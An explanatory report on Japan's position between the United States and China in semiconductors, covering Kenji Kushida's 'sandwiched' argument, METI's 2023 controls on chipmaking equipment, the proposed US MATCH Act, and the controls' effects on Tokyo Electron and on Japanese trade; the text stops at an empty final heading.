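# Kenji Kushida on Japan between the United States and China in semiconductors

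## Kushida's account of Japan between the United States and China

Japanese companies make many of the machines and materials that semiconductor factories need. Japan relies on the United States for defence and its government names China as a security threat, but its economy depends on trade with both. Kenji Kushida, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, describes Japan as "sandwiched" between the two powers. His account is mostly about diplomacy and trade, but he also briefly explains why Japan joined American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China.

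Kushida holds a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and worked at Stanford University before joining Carnegie in February 2022, according to *Kenji Kushida*, a profile by the Canon Institute for Global Studies, a Japanese institute where he is also a fellow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Kenji Kushida* lists his research themes as Japan's political economy, startups, Silicon Valley, the politics of technology, demographics and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The list does not include semiconductors or trade restrictions.

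### Chipmaking and the October 2022 controls

Chips start as thin discs of silicon called wafers. Chipmaking equipment is the machinery that cleans, coats, patterns, etches, heats and inspects those wafers. Chipmaking materials are the supplies a factory uses up: the wafers themselves, light-sensitive coatings, gases and chemicals. Tokyo Electron, Lasertec and Nikon sell equipment, and Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo sell materials. Fortune (2024) put the Japanese share of the materials market at about 48 percent. Factories use the newest and finest processes to make advanced chips, and older processes to make mature chips for cars, appliances and industrial machinery.

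An export control bars certain goods or technology from leaving a country without a government licence. Its effect depends largely on how officials treat exporters' applications, because the same rule can be a formality for one buyer and a ban for another. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) writes the list of controlled items and grants the licences.

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce announced new export controls against China. *China determined not to be slowed by U.S. chip controls*, from the Tokyo-based Institute of Geoeconomics, summarised them as two rules. The first barred China from obtaining advanced computing chips made with processes of 16/14 nanometres or finer, or the facilities to make them. (The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process with a nanometre figure, and smaller numbers are newer.) The second was an embargo on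 products and technology for building supercomputers.

Masayuki Nakano, of a Japanese centre that advises companies on security-related trade, divided the tightened US chip rules into five parts in a conference talk, *中国向け半導体製造関連規制強化* (2023). Some restrictions depended on what a buyer would do with an item, such as making chips or building a supercomputer. Others covered particular companies on the US trade blacklist or added items to the US control list. The remaining part limited what American companies and individuals could supply to certain chip projects, even when the goods fell outside US export law.

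American export law can also apply to an item shipped from a third country. Nakano lists three such cases: the item originated in the United States, it contains more than a set share of American content, or its maker used American technology that the rules cover. A Japanese machine that fit none of these cases could still go to China without an American licence. To control those exports, Washington needed the Japanese government to write its own rule.

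Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, argued in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Why the semiconductor competition between the U.S. and China is significant* that U.S. chip controls were meant to keep China behind in semiconductors. He pointed out that the United States did not rely on China for semiconductors, though it did for batteries and pharmaceutical ingredients. Taiwan and South Korea led in manufacturing advanced chips, the United States led in designing them, and Japan, the United States and the Netherlands dominated production equipment. China trailed in all three areas. American officials regarded artificial intelligence and quantum technology as the basis of future weapons, and both need advanced chips. Suzuki stressed that the controls applied only to advanced chips.

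Kushida described the American request to Japan and the Netherlands as pressure to choose between their economic interests and Washington's strategic aims. The press reported at the end of January 2023 that the two governments had agreed. Two weeks later, a reporter raised the matter in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), and the concern was how much it would hurt an industry whose largest overseas market was China. METI issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July, according to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

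### The argument of September 2025

Kushida gave the fullest statement of his view more than two years later, in *What Awaits Japan's Next Prime Minister* (Kushida, 2025). Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba had announced his resignation on 7 September 2025, and the essay surveys what his successor would inherit. Most of it is about elections and the internal rules of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's dominant party. A few pages, under the heading "Sandwiched and Shaken Down", cover foreign relations. On the social network Bluesky, Kushida (2025) said he had aimed the piece at the space between quick commentary and slower academic work, so it can be expected to offer more proof than the former and less than the latter.

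Kushida begins with China, which the Japanese government has explicitly identified as a primary security threat, although Japanese companies depend on Chinese supply chains and customers. As evidence of this dependence, he notes that Japan's exports to China were worth slightly more than its exports to the United States between 2020 and 2022, but he gives no totals for either country. His earlier commentary, *Japan Is Trying to Be a Model Partner* (2025), put the American share of Japan's exports at approximately 21 percent and the Chinese share at 19 percent, so by his figures the United States was again Japan's largest export market by April 2025.

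The argument depends on Japan having two very large markets of similar size, neither of which it could easily replace, and a gap of two percentage points in either direction does not change that. Kushida himself raises a bigger complication. A sizable portion of what Japan ships to China goes on to the United States, so counting exports by first destination overstates Japan's dependence on Chinese buyers and understates its dependence on American ones. He concludes only that the effect of US tariffs is hard to predict. But an American tariff can also reduce Japanese sales to China, so the two sides of the sandwich are less separate than the image suggests.

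For defence, Japan relies on its security alliance with the United States, including the "nuclear umbrella", the American commitment to use nuclear weapons to deter an attack on Japan. Kushida writes that Tokyo positioned itself as Washington's strongest ally in the Pacific and followed US sanctions on China "in areas such as semiconductor-related equipment", as it followed US sanctions on Russia and Iran. He implies that because Japan depends on the United States for its survival, it goes along with US restrictions even when they affect a market it values.

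In Kushida's view, this arrangement was fairly stable for some years. Friction with Beijing came and went, worsening when Japan's leadership moved to the right, and Taiwan was a constant worry. The second Trump administration upset the balance, and here Kushida's focus shifts from China to the United States.

### Security as leverage in the tariff talks

Trump had also complained about the alliance in his first term, but Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, kept the complaints from becoming policy by cultivating an unusually friendly relationship with him. Japan no longer had that protection in 2025, when Trump called the alliance "one-sided" because it obliges the United States to defend Japan but not the reverse. He repeated the charge at a cabinet meeting in April. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, visited Japan in March to offer reassurance, but reports had just come out of the Pentagon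 that work on integrating the two countries' forces would be paused. Kushida concluded in April that the alliance had become "a card for negotiations" and that Washington no longer discussed security and trade separately.

Japanese officials had hoped that Japan's record as a loyal ally and its position next to China would spare it the worst tariffs, but it got no special treatment. The car industry, Japan's largest, depends heavily on American buyers. Kushida argues that the threat of very high tariffs, together with doubts about the alliance, left Japan with little to bargain with in the talks.

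Japan and the United States reached a deal in July 2025, the day after Japan's ruling coalition lost its majority in the upper house. According to Kushida, the deal lowered tariffs on most Japanese goods, including cars, to 15 percent. In return, Japan promised to invest about $550 billion in the United States, in projects that the Trump administration would select. Once a project had paid back the initial investment, the United States would keep 90 percent of the profit. If Japan declined to invest, the United States could raise the tariffs again. The two sides at first described their obligations quite differently because they had nothing in writing. Japan's negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, obtained a written text on his tenth trip to Washington. When Kushida wrote, opponents were challenging the legal basis of many of the tariffs in American courts.

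Kushida compared the $550 billion to Japan's entire tax revenue for a year. In October 2025 he told *PBS NewsHour* that much of Japan saw no alternative to paying, since higher tariffs would hurt more than many of the investments. He said some people in Japan feared that Trump might trade Taiwan away for a settlement with Beijing. He added that some experts say Japan has "no plan B" to relying on the United States.

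The tariffs also affected the chip industry. Using estimates from the broadcaster NHK, Kushida listed about $3.5 billion of Japanese chipmaking equipment among the affected exports to the United States, compared with roughly $40 billion for the car sector. He does not connect this figure with the export controls, which also affected Japanese toolmakers. In 2025, a Japanese toolmaker needed a licence from METI to sell certain machines abroad, a requirement that arose from an American request, and its American customers faced a tariff on what it sold them.

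### The formula and the forecast

Kushida thinks that Ishiba and his predecessor, Fumio Kishida, handled this reasonably well "given the cards" they held. He sums up their approach as staying unwaveringly loyal to the United States, keeping relations with China as cordial as possible, and strengthening ties with everyone else, from India and Southeast Asia to the European Union and NATO.

Kushida cites several small improvements in Japan's relations with China. When Ishiba met Xi Jinping in November 2024, neither man explicitly raised the islands that both countries claim. In June 2025 China resumed importing Japanese seafood, ending a two-year ban that followed Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima plant. China also refrained from naming Japan when it celebrated the eightieth anniversary of victory in the Second World War. On Japan's wider ties, Kushida points to Ishiba's good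 start with President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea and to a visit by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, whom Ishiba took to see a semiconductor plant.

Other observers described much the same policy. CSIS's *Japan's Response to Trump 2.0* called it a dual strategy of close ties with Washington and stronger relations with like-minded countries. Kushida's version differs by including China. This part of the policy is the most vulnerable to a change of leader, because a prime minister can damage relations with Beijing with a speech or a shrine visit without affecting the US alliance.

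One can object that Japan gained rather little from its loyalty. By Kushida's own account, the most faithful ally in the Pacific ended up with a 15 percent tariff and an investment pledge on terms it did not choose. He would presumably answer that Japan had no better option, and in April he wrote that walking away from the United States was "not on the table". That is a reason to see the formula as the least bad course, but it does not show that Japan gained anything by following Washington on chip equipment in particular, and Kushida never claims that it did.

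Kushida wrote that if the next LDP leader took a hawkish line on China, South Korea or any other country, Japan would probably feel "far deeper pain" from its position between the powers. Later in the essay he names disputed islands, a more assertive defence posture and arguments over wartime history as the likely causes of a quarrel. He does not say how to measure the pain, when it would come or what Beijing would do, so export restrictions on goods that Japanese industry needs, a boycott or a diplomatic freeze would all fit his forecast.

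The LDP chose Sanae Takaichi, whom Kushida had placed furthest to the right of the candidates in the previous year's contest. In *Is Takaichi Japan's Future?* (2025), published on 10 October, he repeated that Japan was "sandwiched" and called her long record of right-wing positions on history worrying. But he was less gloomy than in his September forecast. She had pledged full support for the American alliance and softened her language during the campaign, and her camp had indicated that she would probably skip her usual autumn visit to Yasukuni, the Tokyo shrine that honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. He wrote that early signs suggested she would be somewhat more centrist than in the past. He was also unsure that she would become prime minister, because Komeito, the LDP's partner of twenty-six years, had just ended their coalition.

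Takaichi took office later that month. In November her remarks about Taiwan set off a dispute with Beijing. The Takshashila Institution's *China-Japan Escalation* (2026) describes what followed as a breakdown of the old way of managing the relationship. Fulco (2026), in *Takaichi and Japan Resist Chinese Pressure*, reports that China restricted rare earth exports and tourism, and that Takaichi's popularity rose. Her party won a landslide on 8 February 2026, after which Caixin's *Japan's New Leader Navigates a High-Stakes Balancing Act* (2026) still presented her main foreign task as balancing Washington and Beijing. Japanese scholars' advice had not changed much either. Kubo (2026), in *How Should Japan Deal with Trump's America?*, urged Tokyo in October to keep the alliance while building up its other partnerships.

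### What Kushida says about the chip controls

Kushida's only comment on the controls in these writings is half a sentence in the September essay, about following American sanctions. The April commentary and the October essay do not mention the controls, and they did not come up in the PBS interview. In 2022, before Japan had any such rule, *How to Take U.S.-Japan Innovation and Technology Cooperation to the Next Level* only listed export controls and semiconductor supply chains among the subjects on which the two governments had agreed to cooperate. His other essay of that year, *How Silicon Valley Can Drive Closer U.S.-Japan Collaboration*, was about cooperation between companies. He does not discuss which machines Japan controls, how METI handles applications or what the suppliers could lose.

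The word "followed" could equally describe a government that gave in to its protector against its own wishes or one that wanted the restrictions and was glad to have someone else to blame. Suzuki leans towards the second reading. In *Japanese Chip Policy in an "Economic National Security" Era*, he told Ebrahimi that American pressure was "a good excuse" for Tokyo to accept limits on equipment for high-end chips, and that he thought Japan hid behind the United States too much when it confronted China. This is one expert's judgement, given in an interview, and it does not contradict Kushida's account that Washington moved first and Tokyo came after. But it suggests that dependence on American protection may be only part of the reason. The text of the Japanese rules offers a better test of the two readings than either man's phrasing, because METI had to decide which machines to list and which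 countries to name.

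## How Japan's 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment work

METI added 23 items to its control list without naming any country. Since 23 July 2023, Japanese companies have needed a licence to ship any of these items abroad, whether to Texas or Shanghai, though a licence for Shanghai is much harder to get.

### From the January understanding to the July rule

For years, China had bought more than 60 percent of its chipmaking equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication. If all three restricted sales together, Chinese factories would struggle to find substitutes. The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023, and Japan's trade ministry, METI, published its draft rule on 31 March.

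The government did not need a new law to introduce the controls. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, by three lawyers (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023), describes the three layers of the system. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires licences for certain exports, a cabinet order names the broad categories, and a METI ordinance gives the technical specifications. The cabinet order already covered chipmaking equipment, so METI only had to expand the list in its own ordinance from 10 types of equipment to 33. It took public comments until 29 April, issued the final text on 23 May and allowed two months before the rule took effect.

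The list was unusual because it was not based on an international agreement. Japan normally controls goods that a multilateral regime has agreed to control. The relevant regime here is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. A Japanese speaker in Ebrahimi's interview said the American request led Japan to restrict something outside such a regime for the first time. He also called Wassenaar obsolete because its decisions must be unanimous and Russia is a member.

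### What the list covers

The International Energy Agency's summary, *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*, sorts the 23 items by manufacturing step. The examples below come from the lawyers' translation of the March draft. Several concern extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns, and the masks that carry those patterns.

| Step | Items | What happens | Example |
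|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines strip residue and oxide from the wafer | Wet cleaners that treat the wafer's surface before drying it |
| Deposition | 11 | Machines lay down thin films | Tools that form a layer of ruthenium, a metal |
| Annealing | 1 | Machines heat the wafer | Annealing tools that work in a vacuum |
| Lithography | 4 | Machines print the circuit pattern with light | Machines that apply and develop light-sensitive coatings for EUV |
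| Etching | 3 | Machines cut away material | Tools for cutting features over 30 times as deep as they are wide |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines look for defects | Testers for EUV masks |

About ten Japanese companies make equipment on the list, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023). They include Tokyo Electron, Screen Holdings, Lasertec and Nikon.

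METI defined the controlled items by what a machine can do, regardless of which chips the buyer intends to make. For example, the entry for one kind of lithography machine applies to those whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more. The exporter multiplies the wavelength by 0.25 and divides the result by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. If the answer is 45 or less, the machine needs a licence.

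That number is roughly the width, in nanometres, of the finest repeating lines the machine can print in one exposure. With 193-nanometre light, the aperture has to be at least 1.07 for the number to fall to 45. A lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so manufacturers put water between the lens and the wafer, which is called immersion lithography. An immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 scores about 36 and needs a licence, while a dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 scores about 52 and does not. The formula therefore separates the two technologies even though it has no term for water. According to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, Japan had not previously controlled these immersion machines, which come overwhelmingly from Nikon and the Dutch company ASML.

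### Selling a listed machine to a Chinese factory

A Japanese company that wants to sell a ruthenium deposition tool to a factory in China first compares the tool with the specifications on METI's control list. The list covers equipment that forms ruthenium layers from metal-organic compounds while keeping the wafer between 20 and 500 degrees Celsius. Such a tool is on the list even if the factory makes only mature chips.

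The type of licence depends on the destination. For the United States and other trusted destinations, an exporter can obtain a bulk licence that covers many shipments. Exports to China do not qualify for the general bulk licences, so the exporter must either seek a narrower one for repeated sales to one established customer or apply for each sale individually. In May 2023, Nakagawa and colleagues could not tell how readily METI would grant the narrower licence. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto 2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, treats individual licences as the normal requirement for China and about 160 other countries. Another 42 countries and regions qualify for bulk licences.

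Trade officials told reporters in 2023 that South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan could keep importing without a licence. According to the lawyers' more precise account, exporters to trusted destinations still need a bulk licence but do not have to apply again for every shipment.

METI then considers who will use the tool and for what. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister at the time, said officials would look for "any danger of military appropriation" and that shipments would continue if they found none. This leaves METI a lot of discretion, because a factory can sell the same chip to a carmaker or an arms manufacturer, and officials in Tokyo have limited means of tracing it. Hamamoto says the bar for advanced equipment bound for China is high in practice.

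The company also needs permission to pass on technical knowledge. Information about using the tool follows the same licensing rules as the tool itself. The rules are stricter for information about designing or manufacturing it, and even a transfer to the United States does not qualify for a general bulk licence.

### How American rules can reach the same machine

An exporter with a METI licence may still be subject to American law. If the tool's maker used American technology, the exporter has to consider the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States treats some goods made abroad as if they were American.

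首藤 (2026), in *時系列で読み解く米中対立と半導体輸出規制の変遷（2020～2025年）*, traces how the United States used this rule against particular Chinese companies. In May 2020 it applied the rule to Huawei and its affiliates, a total of 115 companies. Factories outside the United States then needed American permission to supply chips that these companies had commissioned, if the factories used equipment derived from certain American technology to make them. In August Washington dropped the condition that Huawei had commissioned the chips. Nearly every Western production line had some American-derived equipment, particularly for etching and deposition, so the rule now covered almost any chip a foreign factory could sell to Huawei.

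In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended this approach to foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and certain other countries. The exemption left METI as the main regulator of machines shipped from Japan, although American parts could still bring some machines under US law. It also gave Tokyo a reason to keep its controls credible, since Washington could withdraw the exemption.

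### Where the Japanese and American designs differ

The US controls target China and explicitly restrict particular buyers, end uses and the work of US persons. Japan's list applies to every destination, and METI distinguishes between buyers when it reviews license applications. A Japanese official can truthfully say that the rule does not single out China, even though a sale to China faces far more scrutiny than a sale to Taiwan.

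CSIS identified gaps in Japan's powers in 2023. US law restricted American engineers from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, but Japanese law did not stop Japanese engineers living abroad from doing the same work. Japan also had no security screening for investment in foreign chip companies. In most industries, investors only had to report to the finance minister within 20 days of investing or paying.

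The remaining gap was re-exports. Japanese controls generally end when a product reaches its approved destination, whereas American controls still apply if the buyer sends it on to another country. METI could ask an exporter to promise to report any onward shipment, but it had no power to punish a broken promise. A listed machine could therefore go legally from Japan to a trusted country and then to China, unless the trusted country's law or American law prohibited it.

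Japan would have had to amend the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to close the gap on engineers abroad, and pass new legislation to screen investment. Its restraint therefore came partly from the limits of its existing law and partly from a wish to protect trade with China.

### How far Japan "followed" the United States

Kushida wrote that Japan "followed U.S. sanctions on China" in chip equipment, and he is right about the order of events. Washington introduced its own controls in October 2022, lobbied Tokyo for months and secured an agreement in principle before METI published its list.

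Nishimura nevertheless said on 31 March that Japan was not coordinating with the United States and was not imposing a ban. The first part of his denial is hard to accept as an account of the rule's origin. Japan's foreign minister was due in China the next day, on the first such visit in more than three years, so Nishimura had good reason to play down the American role. His statement is more accurate as a description of the rule itself. "Sanctions" is a poor word for the rule because METI applied it to all destinations, kept the power to approve sales to China and left out any restriction on Japanese engineers abroad.

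The Spokesman-Review reported that the list was broader than expected and similar in scope to the American restrictions. This suggests that Tokyo did not simply give in, since a reluctant government could have tried to satisfy its ally with fewer machines. But an analyst quoted by The Washington Times (2023) saw "lingering ambivalence" in Tokyo about restricting China. Most plausibly, Japan accepted much of the American aim but wanted to decide for itself how much trade to give up. Kushida's "followed" describes Japan's acceptance of that aim well, but it misses the discretion that METI kept.

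### What Japan has added since 2023

METI has continued to tighten its rules. Its *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2024) lists four items added in September 2024: imaging equipment, technology for a newer transistor design called gate-all-around, quantum computers, and chips that work at very low temperatures. The ministry also planned to make companies report before transferring ten sensitive technologies abroad, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. If discussions with a company did not resolve METI's concerns, the ministry would ask it to apply for a licence.

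A larger group of additions took effect on 28 May 2025. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) translated parts of the proposal for these additions, which covered testing and measurement equipment, design software, materials and chips. The final text also covered masks, chips with high memory bandwidth and cryogenic cooling equipment. The press counted 21 new items, but TIMEWELL, the company that publishes Hamamoto's guide, says METI does not use that number.

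In October 2025 METI strengthened its catch-all controls, which can require a licence for goods that are not on the list. Exporters of ordinary chips and inspection equipment now have to check the buyer and the intended use, including for sales to China. METI can also order a licence application for a shipment to a trusted country if it suspects that the goods will go elsewhere, which partly addresses the re-export problem. At the same time, it expanded its End User List to 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions. Listing does not ban sales to an organisation, but it requires exporters to look more closely at that buyer.

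Since February 2026 the controls have also covered equipment containing certain reprogrammable chips. METI already controlled those chips when companies sold them separately, but an exporter could avoid the rule by building one into a larger product. Hamamoto notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement's members had not agreed to this control. Japan has again gone beyond the regime, which suggests that it has its own reasons for tightening controls, though allies may have encouraged some of these changes. METI opened further amendments for comment in October 2026 and had not issued them by 6 November.

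### Congress and the exemption for Japan

These additions have not satisfied Congress. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) argued in April that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment were stricter than those of close allies and put American companies at a disadvantage. One complaint concerns maintenance. Japan and the Netherlands let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories, even machines now too advanced to sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. A factory that bought its equipment before the controls can therefore keep it running with the manufacturer's help.

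Ricketts sponsored the Senate version of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House version on 2 April 2026. As introduced, the bill would give Japan, the Netherlands and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, another supporter.

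Baumgartner offered a revised text at that stage, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It would require US agencies to identify, within 90 days, the Chinese factories making advanced chips and the equipment that China cannot produce in volume at comparable quality. American diplomats would ask allies to restrict sales of that equipment to all of China, refuse exports to the named factories by default, and require licenses for servicing there. Allies would have 240 days, with one possible extension of up to 60 days. If an ally fell short, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on its exports, for example by removing existing exemptions.

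The revised bill accepts foreign rules with "the same practical effect", so Japan could keep a list that names no country. Japan would, however, have much less discretion over licence applications. Nishimura promised to allow sales unless officials found a military danger, whereas the bill would require METI to refuse applications involving named factories by default. Washington could lift its controls once Japan complied, but would have to restore them if Japan materially weakened its rules, including through lenient licensing.

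In July Senate leaders moved to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which gives the allies' deadline as 150 days again. Negotiators had softened the servicing provision so that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than being banned outright. On 4 December the defence package had not yet been released, and the MATCH Act was not law.

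The United States has sometimes favoured looser controls on chip exports. Washington was allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China case by case, and in 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's campaign against an earlier bill on chip exports. Japan could therefore face a demand to refuse more equipment sales while American companies could still apply to sell advanced chips to China.

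## What Japanese equipment and materials firms stand to lose

In February 2023, a reporter asked Nishimura about the planned restrictions, noting that China had taken 33 percent of Japanese equipment makers' overseas sales in fiscal 2021. The reporter believed that a semiconductor agreement with Washington had already crushed Japan's chip industry once, and asked whether joining the American restrictions would hurt the country. According to METI's record of the exchange, Nishimura attributed much of the earlier decline to Japanese companies' habit of developing technology in-house. He said the government had not yet decided on new restrictions. His officials had asked companies about the tightened American rules, and none had reported a significant direct impact.

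That answer concerned American law, which applied to only some Japanese machines, while a Japanese rule would cover every machine on its list. But the reporter's 33 percent figure included all equipment sold to China, and METI later listed only certain advanced types.

In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi put Japan's exports under the main customs code for chipmaking equipment at $19 billion in 2022, the second largest of more than 5,600 product codes. China and Hong Kong bought $5.8 billion of that, or 30 percent. In his discussion of tariffs, Kushida cited an estimate of about $3.5 billion for equipment exports to the United States. The two figures come from different sources, but they suggest that China is the larger market for Japanese toolmakers.

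### Tokyo Electron's sales to China

Tokyo Electron is one of the six largest equipment makers in the world. In the year to March 2023, the last before Japan's controls, it sold ¥527 billion of equipment in China, according to Statista's *Sales of Tokyo Electron Ltd. in fiscal year 2023, by region* (2023). The following year, China's share of its sales passed 40 percent. The company said in AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2024 Earnings Call* that the share rose both because Chinese customers had invested in mature chips all year and because makers of advanced chips were adjusting their spending.

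China's share of the company's sales fell again in early 2025, to 34.3 percent in January to March, down 8.4 percentage points from the previous quarter, according to AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. The company's profits and margins imply total sales of about ¥655 billion in both quarters, so its sales to China must have dropped by roughly ¥55 billion. Customers elsewhere, mostly in South Korea and Taiwan, made up the whole difference.

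*Tokyo Electron Q1 FY2026 slides* reports that China's share of the company's sales recovered to 38.6 percent in April to June 2025. Sales to China slipped a little further, to about ¥212 billion, but the share rose because sales to everyone else fell faster. Tokyo Electron was still selling about 60 percent more to China per quarter than in the year before the controls.

### Losing controlled sales and losing all sales

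In the same quarter, Tokyo Electron had total sales of ¥549.5 billion, a gross margin of 46.2 percent and an operating profit of ¥144.6 billion. If sales to China earned the average margin, and the company found no other buyers and did not cut research or overheads, each ¥100 of lost sales would reduce operating profit by about ¥46.

| Part of China sales lost | Sales lost | Share of total sales | Fall in operating profit |
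|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | ¥21 billion | 4% | 7% |
| One quarter | ¥53 billion | 10% | 17% |
| All | ¥212 billion | 39% | 68% |

The first two rows are illustrations. Outsiders cannot calculate the real proportion because, as Hayakawa and colleagues point out, neither the Japanese nor the American authorities disclose how much trade their controls stop. But the rows differ enough to matter whatever the true figure is. To make up the loss, the company's sales elsewhere would have to grow by 6 percent if METI refuses a tenth of its sales to China, and by 63 percent if trade with China stops altogether.

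Tokyo Electron's total sales rose from ¥552 billion in October to December 2025 (Quartr, *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q3 2026 earnings summary*) to ¥712 billion in the next quarter (Quartr, *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2026 earnings summary*, 2026), as customers bought tools for making advanced processors and the memory used in AI servers. A boom like this can make up for sales lost to many refused licences, but it would not last forever, and the MATCH Act's wider restrictions would lower Japanese firms' position in the industry rankings.

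### Exports after July 2023

In a 2025 study in the *Journal of the Japanese and International Economies*, Hayakawa and colleagues tried to measure how the 2023 equipment controls affected trade. They used Japan's monthly exports to 151 countries from January 2021 to December 2023. They mainly compared exports to China, for which exporters need individual licences, with exports to the 42 countries and regions that qualify for bulk licences. They also compared chipmaking equipment with 27 similar kinds of machinery that the new rule did not cover. If the controls reduced trade, equipment exports to China should have fallen relative to both.

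In the main estimate, exports to China after the rule took effect were about 75 percent higher than the comparison would predict (the model works in logarithms, and its coefficient of 0.562 converts to e^0.562, or roughly 1.75). Two other versions of the model, which allowed for seasonal patterns and for existing trends, gave increases of 70 and 78 percent. Exports had already risen by about 21 percent between the announcement in March and the start of the controls in July, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

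The paper's claim that the restriction "significantly increased" exports is stronger than its method can support. The model controls for anything that affected all Japanese goods going to China in a given month, and anything that affected chipmaking equipment everywhere, but not for a surge in Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment. Japan's equipment exports to the comparison group, the bulk-licence countries, also fell after March 2023, mainly because Taiwan bought less, and this makes the increase in exports to China look larger. The 75 percent figure is best read as a measure of how strong Chinese demand was relative to demand elsewhere, while the controls were too narrow to restrain it.

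Customs codes also make losses hard to identify. Japan records all its chipmaking equipment under one code, so several sales of uncontrolled machines can hide the lost sale of a controlled one. Chinese import statistics use ten categories. They show that imports of physical vapour deposition tools from Japan fell by about 65 percent, while imports of one type of lithography machine rose to about five times the expected level. The authors suspect these were older models, which Japan does not control, for making power chips for electric cars. But even these ten categories mix controlled and uncontrolled machines.

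METI's 2023 list included one inspection item, the EUV mask tester, and exports of inspection equipment to China also rose afterwards. China has not been able to buy EUV machines since 2019, so it had little use for the testers, and the extra sales were presumably of other inspection tools. It also had little use for the EUV coating machines on the list, so some of the 2023 restrictions covered equipment that Japan was hardly selling to China.

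The data end five months after the rule took effect, so the study cannot show the long-run cost. It does rule out the collapse in trade that the reporter's question implied, at least in 2023.

### Stockpiling and the threat from Chinese toolmakers

Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy equipment early, because they expected more controls each year and a future export ban could not block machines they already had. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compiled the accounts of the leading equipment makers and found that Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing machines, did better in China than in the rest of the world as the restrictions tightened, as did ASML and the leading American firms. In July 2024, executives at ASML and another European toolmaker, ASM, said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and CSIS concluded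 that many of the machines had probably not yet been installed.

Stockpiling brings sales forward, so some revenue from 2023 and 2024 may have come at the expense of later years. Demand for mature-chip tools is more durable, because the Chinese government wants the country to make its own chips and the controls left this equipment largely open to trade. SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association, recorded $49.3 billion of equipment sales in China in 2025, almost the same as in 2024. China was the largest market for the sixth year running, which the rating agency JCR's *半導体製造装置メーカー各社の 26/3 期決算の注目点* (2026) attributes to firm demand for mature-chip tools. But the world market grew by 15 percent, so China's share fell from 42 to 37 percent.

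CSIS argues that equipment makers can sell elsewhere the advanced machines that China can no longer buy, because world demand for chips determines how many tools manufacturers need. If a factory is not built in China, another will be built in Taiwan or the United States and buy the same equipment. Tokyo Electron's experience in early 2025 fits this argument well. The argument fails, however, when a Chinese factory stays where it is and buys a Chinese machine instead.

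In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that factories in China bought, according to CSIS, or about 15 percent, as the equity research firm Bernstein estimates. Almost all of that equipment was for making mature chips. This is awkward for Japan because export controls have steered Japanese firms towards the part of the Chinese market where local rivals are strongest. In a $49 billion market, every ten percentage points of market share that Chinese firms gain costs foreign suppliers about $5 billion a year.

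It is hard to say how far the controls are to blame for this competition. In 2015, well before the modern controls, a Chinese government roadmap set a target for domestic firms to supply half of certain mature-chip equipment by 2020. In 2019 Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory-chip maker, had more than 800 people working to remove American technology from its supply chain. No significant American controls applied to it yet, but it feared future ones. CSIS accepts that the controls made Beijing and Chinese companies keener to replace foreign tools, but argues that they also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts and expertise. Some of the lost business would have gone to Chinese rivals anyway. A Japanese firm deciding whether to support tighter controls has to weigh the sales it would lose now against the possibility that a better-supplied Chinese competitor would take them later.

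### Suppliers whose products nobody banned

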